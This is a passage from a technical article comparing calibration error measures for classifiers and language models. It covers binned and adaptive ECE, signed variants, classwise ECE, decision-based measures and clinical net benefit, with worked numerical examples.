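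A review may cost more than the reviewer's fee, r, because waiting for it can do harm, for example if a patient's condition worsens. Suppose this harm is worth 2r per case and a mistake costs 10r. Each review then costs 3r, and the threshold falls to 0.70. Acting on all 1,000 answers costs 2,000r, while reviewing them all costs 3,000r. The cautious model still sends every case to review and wastes 1,000r, while the sure model wastes nothing. Without the delay, and with a mistake still costing 10r, the sure model wasted 1,000r and the cautious model wasted nothing.

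Under-confidence can also make a user review answers that are good enough to use without review. In the three-signal example, the correct combination gives a confidence of 0.985 in the 520 cases where all three signals agree and 0.80 in the other 480. If a mistake costs 10r, the user acts on the 520, makes 8 mistakes and pays for 480 reviews, for a total of 560r. The plain average of the three forecasts gives 0.80 and 0.60 for the same two groups. Both are below the 0.90 threshold, so the user reviews all 1,000 cases and pays 1,000r.

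A forecaster that has one signal and always states 0.80 also costs the user 1,000r. The average is more accurate, but at these prices its two additional signals save the user nothing. The average's ECE of 0.192 therefore reflects a real loss, even though gaining the signals improved the model. The over-confident model that counts one signal three times is worse, because its user acts on every answer and pays 2,000r.

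### Evidence from clinical risk models

Doctors often use a predicted risk to decide whether to treat a patient or order a test, with no separate option to review the prediction. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, studied how miscalibration affects such decisions. They measured a model's value by its net benefit at a risk threshold t:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

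Here N is the number of patients, TP the number the model correctly classifies as positive, and FP the number it wrongly classifies as positive. The threshold t sets how much a false positive counts relative to a true positive. With t = 0.2 the weight is 1/4, so finding one cancer is worth four unnecessary biopsies. Van Calster and Vickers called a model harmful if its net benefit was lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one.

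They simulated 500,000 patients for each combination of event rate and AUC, then distorted the calibrated risks in four ways without changing the ranking of patients. Every distortion reduced net benefit, but not all of them made the model harmful:

| Distortion of the risks | Where the model could be harmful |
|---|---|
| Too high overall | at thresholds above the event rate |
| Too low overall | at thresholds below the event rate |
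| Too extreme | on both sides of the event rate |
| Too close to the event rate | nowhere |

To explain the last row, suppose each stated risk lies between the event rate and the patient's true risk. If the threshold is above the event rate, any patient whose stated risk exceeds the threshold also has a true risk above it, so every treatment the model recommends is justified. The model may miss patients who need treatment, but it can't do worse than treating no one. If the threshold is below the event rate, the same reasoning shows that the model can't do worse than treating everyone.

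This supports the view that caution is safer, but only in comparison with having no model at all, which is a low standard. Also, a prediction that is too close to the event rate is not necessarily under-confident. If the event rate is 20% and a model gives a risk of 0.3 to patients whose true risk is 0.4, its prediction is too close to the event rate. But it is over-confident in the more likely answer, "no event", which it gives a probability of 0.7 when the true probability is 0.6. Being too close to the event rate and being under-confident are the same thing when the event rate is 50%.

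Van Calster and Vickers also tested a model that predicted whether lymph nodes remaining after chemotherapy for testicular cancer held only benign tissue, in which case surgery brings no benefit. The model was developed with data from 150 patients in Norway and tested on 315 patients in Indiana, for whom its probabilities were too extreme. It was harmful at thresholds up to 0.15 and between 0.65 and 0.90, and recalibration removed the harm. In another published example, a version of the Framingham heart disease score overestimated risk for British patients, between 6% and 9% of whom developed the disease within ten years. The score was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher.

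In one simulation, adding a marker to a model raised its AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 at an event rate of 20%. If the extended model was miscalibrated, the gain in net benefit shrank, and at some thresholds the original, calibrated model was better. This happened whether the extended model's risks were too extreme or too close to the event rate, but the effect was larger when they were too extreme. A model with better ranking can therefore lead to worse decisions than the model it replaces, and pulling its risks towards the event rate does not fully protect against this.

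### Measures built on decisions

A developer who publishes a model usually does not know its users' thresholds. For this case, *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares each user's payoff with what that user would have earned by relying on the base rate alone. U-calibration error is the largest shortfall among all users whose payoffs stay within fixed limits.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a good Brier score does not protect every user from doing worse than they would with the base rate. In their example, an event happens half the time, and a forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of the base rate. One user can bet on the event, winning 0.9 or losing 0.1, or bet against it, winning 0.1 or losing 0.9. If this user relies on the base rate, they always bet on the event and earn 0.4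 per round on average. If they follow the over-confident forecaster, they earn only 0.3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no other single bounded scoring rule protects every user either. A low calibration error does. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, no user's shortfall per round relative to using the base rate can exceed four times the calibration error.

Hu and Wu get the opposite result for an under-confident forecaster. The event again happens half the time, and the forecaster predicts 3/4 whenever it is going to happen and 1/4 whenever it is not. The ECE is 0.25, but the U-calibration error is 0 because no user would do better by using the base rate instead. This agrees with the clinical simulations, in which predicted risks too close to the event rate never made a model harmful.

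Hu and Wu consider this standard too weak, and propose the calibration decision loss. It is the most a user could gain from having the forecasts recalibrated, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The same forecaster does badly on this measure. A user with a threshold just below 1/4 acts every time the forecaster says 1/4, although the event never happens on those occasions, and can lose about a sixth of the payoff range. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) calls the measure "actionable" because a low value guarantees that no user with bounded payoffs could gain much by changing their responses to the forecasts in hindsight.

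This measure ranks the cautious and sure models in the opposite order to the one suggested by the cost of reviews. The table gives the largest extra cost per case that each model can cause, in three units. The forecast is the probability that the model's answer is right.

| Unit of cost | Cautious model (0.65) | Sure model (0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review, r | 0.43 | 3.00 |
| Cost of a mistake, e | 0.15 | 0.15 |
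| Most that the choice can change the outcome of one case | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The last row is the calibration decision loss. Acting instead of reviewing saves r if the answer is right and loses e − r if it is wrong, and the measure divides the model's loss by the larger of these two amounts. The sure model does the most damage when e is close to 20r. The choice can then change the outcome by 19r, so a loss of 3r is a modest share. The cautious model does the most damage when e is about 2.9r, where the choice matters much less, so a smaller loss is a larger share. All three units are reasonable, and they give three different answers about which model is worse.

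Hu and Wu also prove that the calibration decision loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. It can be far below the ECE when the errors are spread across the scale, because each user is affected only by the forecasts near their threshold. Suppose 10,000 forecasts fall into 100 equal groups spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each is too high by 0.01. The ECE is 0.01, but the calibration decision loss is at most 0.0008.

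### The case for an equal penalty

The strongest reason for a general-purpose metric to treat over-confidence and under-confidence alike is that it can't account for how harmful each is to a particular user. Penalizing over-confidence more heavily suits a user for whom one mistake is as bad as ten reviews, but not one for whom it is only as bad as four. Sumler and colleagues themselves say that equal treatment works well when all of a model's probabilities need to be calibrated.

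Averaging over many possible users gives some support to this. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* that, for a fixed set of costs, scoring a forecast by the cost of the best decision based on it gives a proper scoring rule. They also explain that averaging such rules over all possible costs gives a strictly proper one.

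If a mistake costs e and every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average loss per case is e times half the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The cautious and sure models then both lose about 11e per 1,000 cases. If the cost of a review, r, is fixed instead and thresholds are still equally likely, the sure model loses about 127r and the cautious one about 38r. Treating under-confidence and over-confidence equally therefore also rests on an assumption about costs, though one that doesn't favour any particular user.

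In the same calculation, doubling a gap quadruples the average loss. This is another problem for ECE, which averages absolute gaps rather than squared ones. Hu and Wu prove that no proper scoring rule has ECE as its decision loss, whereas the average squared gap is the decision loss of the Brier score.

A penalty on over-confidence alone also rewards needlessly low confidence. A two-class model that always states 0.5 would get a perfect score of 0 as long as its favoured class was right at least half the time. In the three-signal example, the plain average and the correct combination would both score 0, although the average costs the user 440r more per 1,000 cases when a mistake costs 10r. A developer could improve the score by lowering all of a model's confidences, without the model learning anything.

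The entropic metric of Sumler and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. It gives under-confidence a negative score, but a forecast of 0.5 scores 0 whatever the outcome. Sumler and colleagues call a score near 0 "safe" rather than calibrated, and suggest checking the individual bins to distinguish a calibrated model from an uncertain one.

The sign of the calibration error still matters. A user who knows e and r can work out the threshold, but also needs to know whether the model's accuracy is on the same side of it as its stated confidence. If a model states 0.85 and has an ECE of 0.10, its accuracy could be 0.75 or 0.95. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a review, the threshold is 0.9, so the user should review every answer in the first case and act on every answer in the second.

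## Adaptive binning and classwise calibration error

ECE has faults besides not showing whether a model is over-confident or under-confident, and researchers have proposed many alternatives. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists 82 metrics. Some group the predictions differently, some correct for chance, and some check the probability of every class instead of only the predicted one. These faults matter when a model gains features, because chance alone can make its ECE rise.

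### Crowded bins, empty bins and the number of bins

Most of a neural network's predictions tend to fall into one or two equal-width bins. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out that those bins contribute most of the ECE. The nearly empty bins hold too few predictions to measure accuracy well. In *Rescaling confidence*, language models stated so few different confidence values that most equal-width bins were empty or nearly empty.

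Researchers have not agreed on how many bins to use. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) say in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* that 10, 15 and 20 are usual. Too few bins let errors cancel, as the second section showed.

Using too many bins leaves few predictions in each. With n predictions and N bins, the strength of the evidence for a small miscalibration of size ε is about nε²/√(2N), according to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026), so four times as many bins require twice as many predictions for the same evidence. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias in the squared version of the error becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions. It cites a rule by Futami and Fujisawa that makes the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data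 would justify twice as many bins.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* shows how much the choice can matter. It reports the Laya model's ECE, averaged over four groups of questions, before and after fitting a separate temperature for each group.

| Bins | Released model | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width | 0.133 | 0.065 |
| 10 equal-width | 0.143 | 0.073 |
| 15 equal-width | 0.149 | 0.085 |
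| 20 equal-width | 0.156 | 0.090 |
| 10 with equal numbers of predictions | 0.141 | 0.091 |

The recalibrated model is better in every row, but going from 5 to 20 equal-width bins raises the released model's ECE by 17% and the recalibrated model's by 38%. Some of this increase is real error that the wide bins hid, and some is chance, which makes up a larger share of a small ECE than of a large one.

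### Small shifts that cause large jumps

Suppose an event always happens in half of the cases and never happens in the other half. A model that gives every case a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 0.501 to the cases where the event happens and 0.499 to the rest, each forecast moves by only 0.001, but the exact calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499 because both values are now 0.499 away from the true frequencies of 1 and 0. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) uses a two-point example of this kind to show that ECE is discontinuous.

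Binned ECE may also jump, depending on the bins. Ten equal-width bins for the probability of class 1 have a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two values and gives an ECE of 0.499. With 15 bins, both values fall in the bin from 0.467 to 0.533, where the gaps cancel, and the ECE stays at 0.

The calibration error for the model's confidence in its favoured class jumps whichever bins are used, because accuracy jumps. At a confidence of 0.5, the model has to guess and is right half of the time. After the shift, its confidence is 0.501 and it is right every time. This is the most extreme form of partial use of a feature, since the model has learned to tell the cases apart but has barely raised its confidence.

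### Chance can make ECE rise with features

On a finite test set, chance gives even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE above 0. In a bin of n calibrated predictions with probability p, the average size of the gap is about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The three rain forecasters from the first section, all perfectly calibrated, show the effect of this as a model gains features. The table gives the average ECE each would get on a record of 100 days, with ten equal-width bins for the probability of rain. The averages are calculated exactly from the binomial distribution, assuming the same number of days with each forecast as before.

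| What the forecaster knows | Bins filled | True error | Average measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the base rate | 1 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 2 | 0 | 0.043 |
| Pressure and wind | 4 | 0 | 0.051 |

The measured ECE rises by 40% from the first forecaster to the last, although all of them are perfectly calibrated. The base-rate forecaster puts all 100 days in one bin, where lucky and unlucky days mostly cancel out. The forecaster with a barometer and a wind vane spreads the same days over four bins, and ECE adds up the chance gap in each.

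The reason is easiest to see when the gaps are squared. Chance then adds p(1 − p)/n for each filled bin, however many predictions the bin holds, where n is the size of the whole test set. Kumar and colleagues describe the total bias as growing in proportion to B/n, where B is the number of bins.

More informative forecasts can also lower measured ECE, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. In the three-signal example, the forecaster with one signal is 80% confident in every answer, and its average measured ECE on 1,000 cases would be about 0.010. The correct combination of three signals fills two bins, but it is 98.5% confident in about half of the cases, and its average would be about 0.009. Chance is therefore most likely to raise ECE when new features spread the forecasts over many values in the middle of the scale.

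The effect becomes about ten times smaller when the test set is 100 times larger. Chance can't explain the high ECEs in the census experiment by Cruz and colleagues, for example, because with 160,000 people and ten bins, a calibrated model would have an average ECE of at most about 0.003, far below the language models' scores.

### Checking an ECE against chance

A simulation can show how large an ECE would arise by chance. It keeps the model's confidences and marks each answer right or wrong at random, with the probability of being right equal to the confidence. The simulated model is perfectly calibrated, so any ECE it has is due to chance. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* ran this simulation 300 times for each group of Laya's answers and took the 95th percentile of the simulated ECEs as the chance level.

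| Questions | Answers | Measured ECE | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 3 to 5 options | 681 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Multiple choice, 11 or more options | 270 | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| Scoring | 89 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 0.154 | 0.195 |

An ECE of 0.154 is within the range of chance for 25 answers, but a smaller ECE of 0.054 is just outside the range for 681. The group of 270 has a lower chance level than the group of 681, despite having fewer answers, because 240 of its answers had a confidence above 0.8. These answers fill few bins, and p(1 − p) is small for most of them.

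In the first row, the signed gap is clearer evidence of miscalibration than the ECE, because chance errors in different bins partly cancel in the signed gap but add up in the ECE. The gap was −0.054, almost three times the roughly 0.018 that chance would typically produce in a calibrated model with these confidences.

Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, ran the same kind of test on a temperature-scaled image classifier. They simulated 10,000 sets of labels, and 170 gave a higher ECE than the real labels did, for a p-value of 0.017.

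Detecting a small miscalibration takes a lot of data. In a simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022), it took more than 10,000 predictions to detect an error of 2%, and fewer than 500 could reveal only errors above 10%. But Lane notes that with enough data, a test will reject any real model, because no model is perfectly calibrated.

### Bins with equal numbers of predictions

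Adaptive binning sorts the predictions by probability and cuts the list into groups of equal size. The bins are then narrow where predictions are dense and wide where they are sparse, and none is empty. Nixon and colleagues introduced adaptive calibration error, which does this separately for each class:

adaptive calibration error = (1 / KR) × Σ |acc(r, k) − conf(r, k)|, summed over K classes and R bins.

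Here conf(r, k) is the mean probability that the model gives to class k in bin r, and acc(r, k) is the fraction of cases in that bin that belong to class k.

Adaptive binning makes comparisons of recalibration methods less dependent on the number of bins. Nixon and colleagues ranked several of these methods for one image network, using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.59 for measures with adaptive bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins.

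Adaptive binning can reverse the trend in measured ECE as a model gains features, though it does not remove the effect of chance. Suppose we sort each calibrated rain forecaster's 100 days into ten bins of ten days, splitting days with the same forecast at random. The average measured ECE is then 0.112 for the base-rate forecaster, 0.090 with pressure, and 0.080 with pressure and wind. Equal-width bins give the same three forecasters an ECE that rises with features. It falls with adaptive bins because all three forecasters fill ten bins and better-informed forecasts have a smaller p(1 − p).

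The figures are also higher than before, because each bin now holds only ten days. Ties cause a related problem for language models whose stated confidence is mostly 95 or 100, since adaptive bins must either split identical confidences arbitrarily or hold unequal numbers of predictions.

### Subtracting the chance error

The debiased estimator comes from weather forecasting, and Kumar and colleagues studied how much data it needs. It works on squared gaps. In each bin, it subtracts an estimate of the amount that chance adds:

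Σ (n_m / n) × [(conf_m − acc_m)² − acc_m(1 − acc_m) / (n_m − 1)],

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.90 and gets 42 of them right, an accuracy of 0.84. The squared gap is 0.0036 and the correction is 0.84 × 0.16 / 49 = 0.0027. This leaves 0.0009, which corresponds to a gap of 0.03 instead of 0.06. With 43 right answers, the correction is larger than the squared gap and the result is negative, so a calibrated model can score slightly below 0 as well as slightly above.

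Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of predictions needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins with the ordinary estimator, but only to the square root of that number with the debiased one. They also tested both on a recalibrated image classifier, comparing estimates from small samples drawn from 7,000 test images with the value for all 7,000. The debiased estimates were much closer, especially with few images or many bins. The correction doesn't restore errors that cancelled within a bin. It applies exactly only to squared gaps, so they offer a heuristic version for absolute gaps.

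### Letting the data choose the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues proposed the monotone sweep, which assumes that a sensible model's accuracy never falls as its confidence rises. They attribute any measured drop from one bin to the next to chance in bins that are too small. The sweep starts with two bins of equal size and adds one at a time until some bin has a lower accuracy than the bin before it. It then uses the last number of bins without such a drop.

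The assumption can fail. In an example from the second section, a model got 46 of 50 answers right at a confidence of 0.82 but only 39 of 50 at 0.88. With two equal bins, the accuracy falls from 92% to 78%, so the sweep goes back to a single bin, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85. The measured error is then 0, although confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in each group.

Kängsepp and colleagues choose the number of bins by cross-validation instead. They prove that computing binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a curve to the test data that maps confidence to accuracy, then measuring how far that curve lies from perfect calibration. With many bins, the curve fits noise in the test set, and ECE includes this noise as miscalibration. Cross-validation fits the curve to part of the test set with various numbers of bins and keeps the number whose curve best predicts the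 outcomes in the rest.

### Replacing bins with smoothing

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, do without bins. They start from the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the forecast in each case. They spread each difference over nearby forecast values with a bell curve of width σ, and add up the curves at every point on the scale from 0 to 1. The measure is the total area between this sum and zero:

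smoothed ECE = ∫ |(1/n) Σ K_σ(t, f_i) × (y_i − f_i)| dt,

where f_i is the forecast, y_i the outcome and K_σ the bell curve, adjusted so that no part of it falls outside the scale. Moving a forecast slightly only moves one curve slightly, so the result can't jump.

In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501, the exact error was 0.499. With σ = 0.05, the curves for the two forecasts almost cancel, and the smoothed ECE is about 0.008. Błasiok and Nakkiran would consider the smaller number right, because they judge a measure by how closely it follows the distance from the forecasts to the nearest calibrated ones. Moving every forecast by 0.001 would make this model calibrated.

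The width σ affects the result much as the number of bins does. A larger σ lets more distant errors cancel, and Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the smoothed ECE never increases with σ. They set σ automatically, in proportion to the calibration error. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which applies the measure to language models, uses a fixed σ of 0.05 to make its figures easier to compare with binned ones.

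Chidambaram and colleagues smooth the model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities. On image classifiers, they found that ordinary binned ECE closely followed their smoothed version. The jumps in binned ECE are a mathematical defect, but this result suggests they may rarely matter for trained networks.

### How the repairs compare

Measuring an estimator's bias requires models whose true calibration error is known. For ten sets of outputs from image networks, Roelofs and colleagues fitted one curve to the distribution of confidences and another to the relation between confidence and accuracy. They used these curves to calculate the true error and to generate 1,000 artificial test sets at each sample size. They measured error using squared gaps between confidence and accuracy.

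Adaptive bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for all three binned estimators (ordinary, debiased and sweep). With adaptive bins, the sweep estimator's average absolute bias was about 31% smaller than the debiased estimator's, but the debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated models. A smoothing-based method did best on calibrated models but had by far the largest bias on realistic ones.

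The choice of estimator also affected which recalibration method looked best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of the ten networks. Choosing by ordinary ECE with 15 equal-width bins led to the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for three networks, and choosing by the sweep did so for seven.

*V-ECE* reports a larger comparison, with 176 two-class models trained on tabular data. Berta, Braun and colleagues fitted a flexible model to the relation between each model's forecasts and the real outcomes, treated that fit as the truth, and drew new outcomes from it. For absolute gaps, most estimators that used the same data for fitting and scoring overestimated the true error in 69% to 98% of trials. Ordinary ECE with 15 adaptive bins was still about as accurate as their proposed estimator, which scores a recalibration on cases it was not fitted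 to. Half of the models had a true error below 0.012, so the comparison mostly describes small errors, where chance matters most.

For a two-class problem, adaptive bins are an easy improvement supported by good evidence. The advantages of the other fixes depend on how well calibrated the model already is.

### Checking every class

Ordinary ECE measures calibration only for the class the model rates most likely. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. The 10% may matter most to the patient, but ECE leaves it out.

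Classwise ECE, which Kull and colleagues proposed, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For class k, it sorts all cases into bins by the probability that the model gave to class k, and compares the mean probability in each bin with the fraction of cases that belong to class k. It weights the absolute gaps by bin size, as ECE does, and then averages over the classes:

classwise ECE = (1/K) × Σ_k Σ_m (|B_mk| / n) × |conf(B_mk) − freq(B_mk)|.

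Nixon and colleagues proposed the same formula under the name static calibration error. Kumar and colleagues use a version that squares the gaps and weights each class, so a hospital could give the aggressive cancer more weight.

Classwise ECE can detect errors that cancel in ordinary ECE. The first section gave an example of a model that always has a confidence of 0.7. Call its two classes A and B. Half of its predictions favour A and are right 80% of the time, and the other half favour B and are right 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0, but the separate classes look different:

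| Cases | Probability of A | How often A is right | Gap for A | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half that favour A | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Half that favour B | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Each class has an error of 0.1, so the classwise ECE is 0.1. The model gives too little probability to A and too much to B.

Kull and colleagues found the same fault in a network trained on photographs in ten categories. After temperature scaling, the network's confidence in its predicted class passed their calibration test. But its probabilities were too high throughout for one class and too low for another, and it failed the classwise version of the test (p < 0.0001). Temperature scaling adjusts a single number shared by all classes, so it can't raise one class's probabilities and lower another's.

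A low classwise ECE still doesn't show that a model is useful. Kull and colleagues warn that a model that always predicts the class base rates also gets almost 0.

### Many classes with probabilities near zero

Classwise ECE is hard to compare between problems because it averages over classes. Suppose the A-or-B model above has 98 more classes, and it correctly gives each of them a probability of 0 every time. These classes add nothing to the sum, but the formula now divides by 100 instead of 2. The classwise ECE therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.002, although the model's predictions for A and B have not changed.

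In any single case, the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the outcome add up to at most 2 over all classes. They reach 2 when the model gives all of its probability to a wrong class. Classwise ECE can therefore never exceed 2/K, so with 1,000 classes even the worst possible model scores no more than 0.002.

Adaptive bins do not solve this and can make it worse. If a class accounts for 1% of cases and the model is good at recognising it, about 99% of the model's probabilities for that class are close to zero. With 15 bins that each hold the same number of predictions, about 14 contain only these tiny probabilities, and the last mixes the confident predictions with a larger number of tiny ones. Equal-width bins similarly crowd together the predictions near 1 for the favoured class.

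Nixon and colleagues therefore suggest a thresholded version, which leaves out probabilities below a small value such as 0.01 or 0.001. In the example with 100 classes, a threshold of 0.01 leaves only A and B. Averaging over only those two classes gives an error of 0.1 again, whereas dividing by 100 would keep it at 0.002. A threshold also hides some errors. If a model gives a dangerous disease a probability of 0.008 in patients of whom 5% have it, a threshold of 0.01 removes the predictions that a doctor would need to check.

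Splitting the data by class also leaves fewer cases in each bin. Nixon and colleagues compared ECE for the predicted class with a version computed separately for each class. After one kind of recalibration on ImageNet, the figures were 0.015 and 0.181. The classes are not equally well calibrated, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images for each of its 1,000 classes, so some of the 0.181 must be due to chance.

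### What the repairs do about direction

All of these measures use absolute values or squares, so none of them can distinguish under-confidence from over-confidence. In the three-signal example, the ECE was 0.192 for the under-confident average of three forecasts and 0.185 for the over-confident model that counts one signal three times. With unlimited data, and therefore no sampling error, the repairs do not change these figures.

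Adaptive binning does not change either model's ECE, because regrouping has no effect when all the gaps have the same sign. The debiased estimator has no chance error to remove, and its root-mean-square gap is 0.192 for the average and 0.185 for the repeated signal. Neither model's accuracy falls as confidence rises, so the sweep does not merge the groups. Smoothing the gaps across confidence levels spreads them out without cancelling any, so the total area is unchanged. Classwise ECE is also 0.192 and 0.185.

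All these measures therefore still give the more accurate model a slightly worse score than the other. They also all rise from 0 to 0.192 when the forecaster with one signal starts to average three signals. The repairs can show that such a rise is not due to chance. On 1,000 cases, a calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.01 by chance, far below 0.192.

Leaving out the absolute value would not let classwise ECE distinguish under-confidence from over-confidence. In every case, the predicted probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one class is right, so the signed gaps always add up to 0 over the classes, as the −0.1 for A and +0.1 for B do in the table. The sign for a single class shows only whether the model gives that class too much or too little probability. In the A-or-B example, giving B too much probability makes the model under-confident when it predicts A and over-confident when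 it predicts B.

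## Measures that keep the direction of the error

A measure can keep the direction of the error by following the usual steps for ECE without taking the absolute value of each gap. This works when the gaps are computed for the predicted class alone, but not when they cover the probabilities of all classes, because those signed gaps always add up to 0. Several research groups have published this signed sum or a close variant, under different names and with different sign conventions.

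| Name and source | Sum over bins, weighted by bin size, of | Over-confident models score |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration score, *Two Sides of Miscalibration* | mean confidence − accuracy | above 0 |
| Confidence bias, Cruz and colleagues | mean confidence − accuracy | above 0 |
| Expected signed calibration error, Lane | accuracy − mean confidence | below 0 |
| Expected signed calibration error, Sumler and colleagues | frequency of class 1 − its mean probability | above or below 0 |
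| Signed calibration error, Cruz and colleagues | mean probability of class 1 − its frequency | above or below 0 |

Lane treats the miscalibration score and the expected signed calibration error as one metric, but their published formulas have opposite signs. A value of −0.05 can therefore mean over-confidence in one paper and under-confidence in another.

### The bins cancel out

The first two measures in the table both equal the overall signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, because the bins cancel out of the sum, as the second section showed. The result is the same with 5 bins or 50, whether they have equal widths or equal numbers of predictions. Lane reports that Verhaeghe and colleagues, who proposed the expected signed calibration error for predicting an irregular heartbeat in intensive-care patients, averaged it over many bin widths to reduce noise. That averaging makes ECE less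 noisy, but it can't change the signed sum.

A model can have a signed gap of 0 and still be miscalibrated. Suppose the cautious and sure models from the fifth section each answer half of a set of questions. The cautious one is always 65% confident, the sure one always 95%, and both are right 80% of the time. Together, their mean confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the signed gap is 0, but the ECE is 0.15. For this reason, Sumler and colleagues recommend reporting the signed measure alongside ECE.

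### Signed errors in the probability of class 1

The last two measures in the table compare the average predicted probability of class 1 with how often class 1 occurs. They show whether the scores are too high or too low overall, which is different from whether the model is over-confident. If it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster always gives a 0.4 chance of rain, the signed calibration error is +0.10. But the forecaster is 60% confident in "dry" and right 70% of the time, so the signed gap is −0.10, which means the forecaster is under-confident.

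Over-confidence can cancel out in the class 1 version. Sumler and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts and added noise to their log-odds. The event then happened more often than forecast in all five bins below 0.5 and less often in all five bins above 0.5. The forecasts were therefore over-confident about the favoured class in every bin, and mean confidence minus accuracy would have been +0.170, the same size as the ECE. The class 1 version was 0.0035, because the errors on the two sides of 0.5 cancelled.

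Cruz and colleagues warn that a value of 0 does not indicate a calibrated classifier. They use the measure to test whether income scores favour one racial group over another, which it is suited to do. Scores for Black people were relatively too high from the base models and relatively too low from the instruction-tuned models. This may be partly because base models keep everyone's score near 0.5, which over-estimates the income of a group with fewer high earners. Instruction-tuned models push scores towards 0 and 1, which has the opposite effect.

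### Signed gaps for each class

*Two Sides of Miscalibration* also computes a miscalibration score for the images of each true class. It then totals the scores of the over-confident and under-confident classes separately, weighting each class by its size, and multiplies each total by the share of classes in that group. The weighted score is the sum of the two results.

This score was negative, meaning under-confident, for 9 of 13 networks tested on ImageNet, including most of the Vision Transformer variants. It was positive for all nine networks tested on three sets of smaller images. Temperature scaling sometimes overshot. For the original Vision Transformer, it cut the ECE from 2.2% to 0.9% but moved the weighted score from +0.393 to −0.353. The ECE figures alone would suggest that the error had shrunk without changing direction.

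The class scores are flawed because they group cases by outcome, which the model does not know when it predicts. A calibrated forecaster who always gives a 0.3 chance of rain is 70% confident every day that it will stay dry. His confidence minus his accuracy is −0.3 on dry days, when he is always right, and +0.7 on rainy days, when he is always wrong. Neither gap is a calibration error. Grouping cases by predicted class avoids this problem.

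The scores can still be useful for recalibration. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* used them to give each class its own temperature, higher for over-confident classes and lower for under-confident ones. On ImageNet, this reduced the ECE of a ConvMixer network from 17.4% to 0.8%, while a single temperature for all classes reduced it only to 8.9%.

### Splitting the error into two parts

Reporting over-confidence and under-confidence as separate numbers prevents them from cancelling. The second section showed how to compute them from binned ECE and the signed gap G, as (ECE + G) / 2 and (ECE − G) / 2. But binned ECE also contains chance error, which this split divides between the two parts. If a calibrated model has an average measured ECE of 0.01 by chance, it will appear to have 0.005 of each on average.

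*V-ECE* defines the parts without bins for a two-class problem. Let f be the predicted probability of class 1, C the true frequency of class 1 among cases with that prediction, and s equal to +1 if f is above 0.5 and −1 if it is below. Then

over-confident part = E[max(s(f − C), 0)],

under-confident part = E[max(s(C − f), 0)],

and the two add up to the full calibration error, E[|f − C|]. With more than two classes, the same split applies to the confidence in the favoured class.

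The difficulty is that C is unknown. Berta, Braun and colleagues estimate the parts in three steps:

1. They divide the test set into five parts and fit a recalibration function to four of them. The function estimates how often class 1 occurs at each predicted probability.
2. For each case in the fifth part, they use the function only to decide whether the model is over-confident or under-confident at that prediction.
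3. They add up confidence minus correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) over the cases marked over-confident, and correctness minus confidence over those marked under-confident. They divide both totals by the number of cases, repeat the procedure for the other four parts, and average.

For example, in the 100 predictions from the second section, the model was under-confident at 0.65 and over-confident at 0.85 and 0.95. At 0.65, its confidences added up to 13 and it got 15 answers right, so the under-confident part is (15 − 13)/100 = 0.02. At the two higher levels, its confidences added up to 73 and it got 69 right, so the over-confident part is (73 − 69)/100 = 0.04.

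If the function wrongly marks the predictions at 0.85 as under-confident, their total of −1.5 goes into the under-confident part. The two parts become 0.005 and 0.025, so their sum falls from 0.06 to 0.03. A wrong mark can only lower the expected result, so on average each estimate is at or below the true value. This depends on fitting the function to other cases. A function fitted to the same cases would mark them according to their chance errors, and every chance error would add to the sum.

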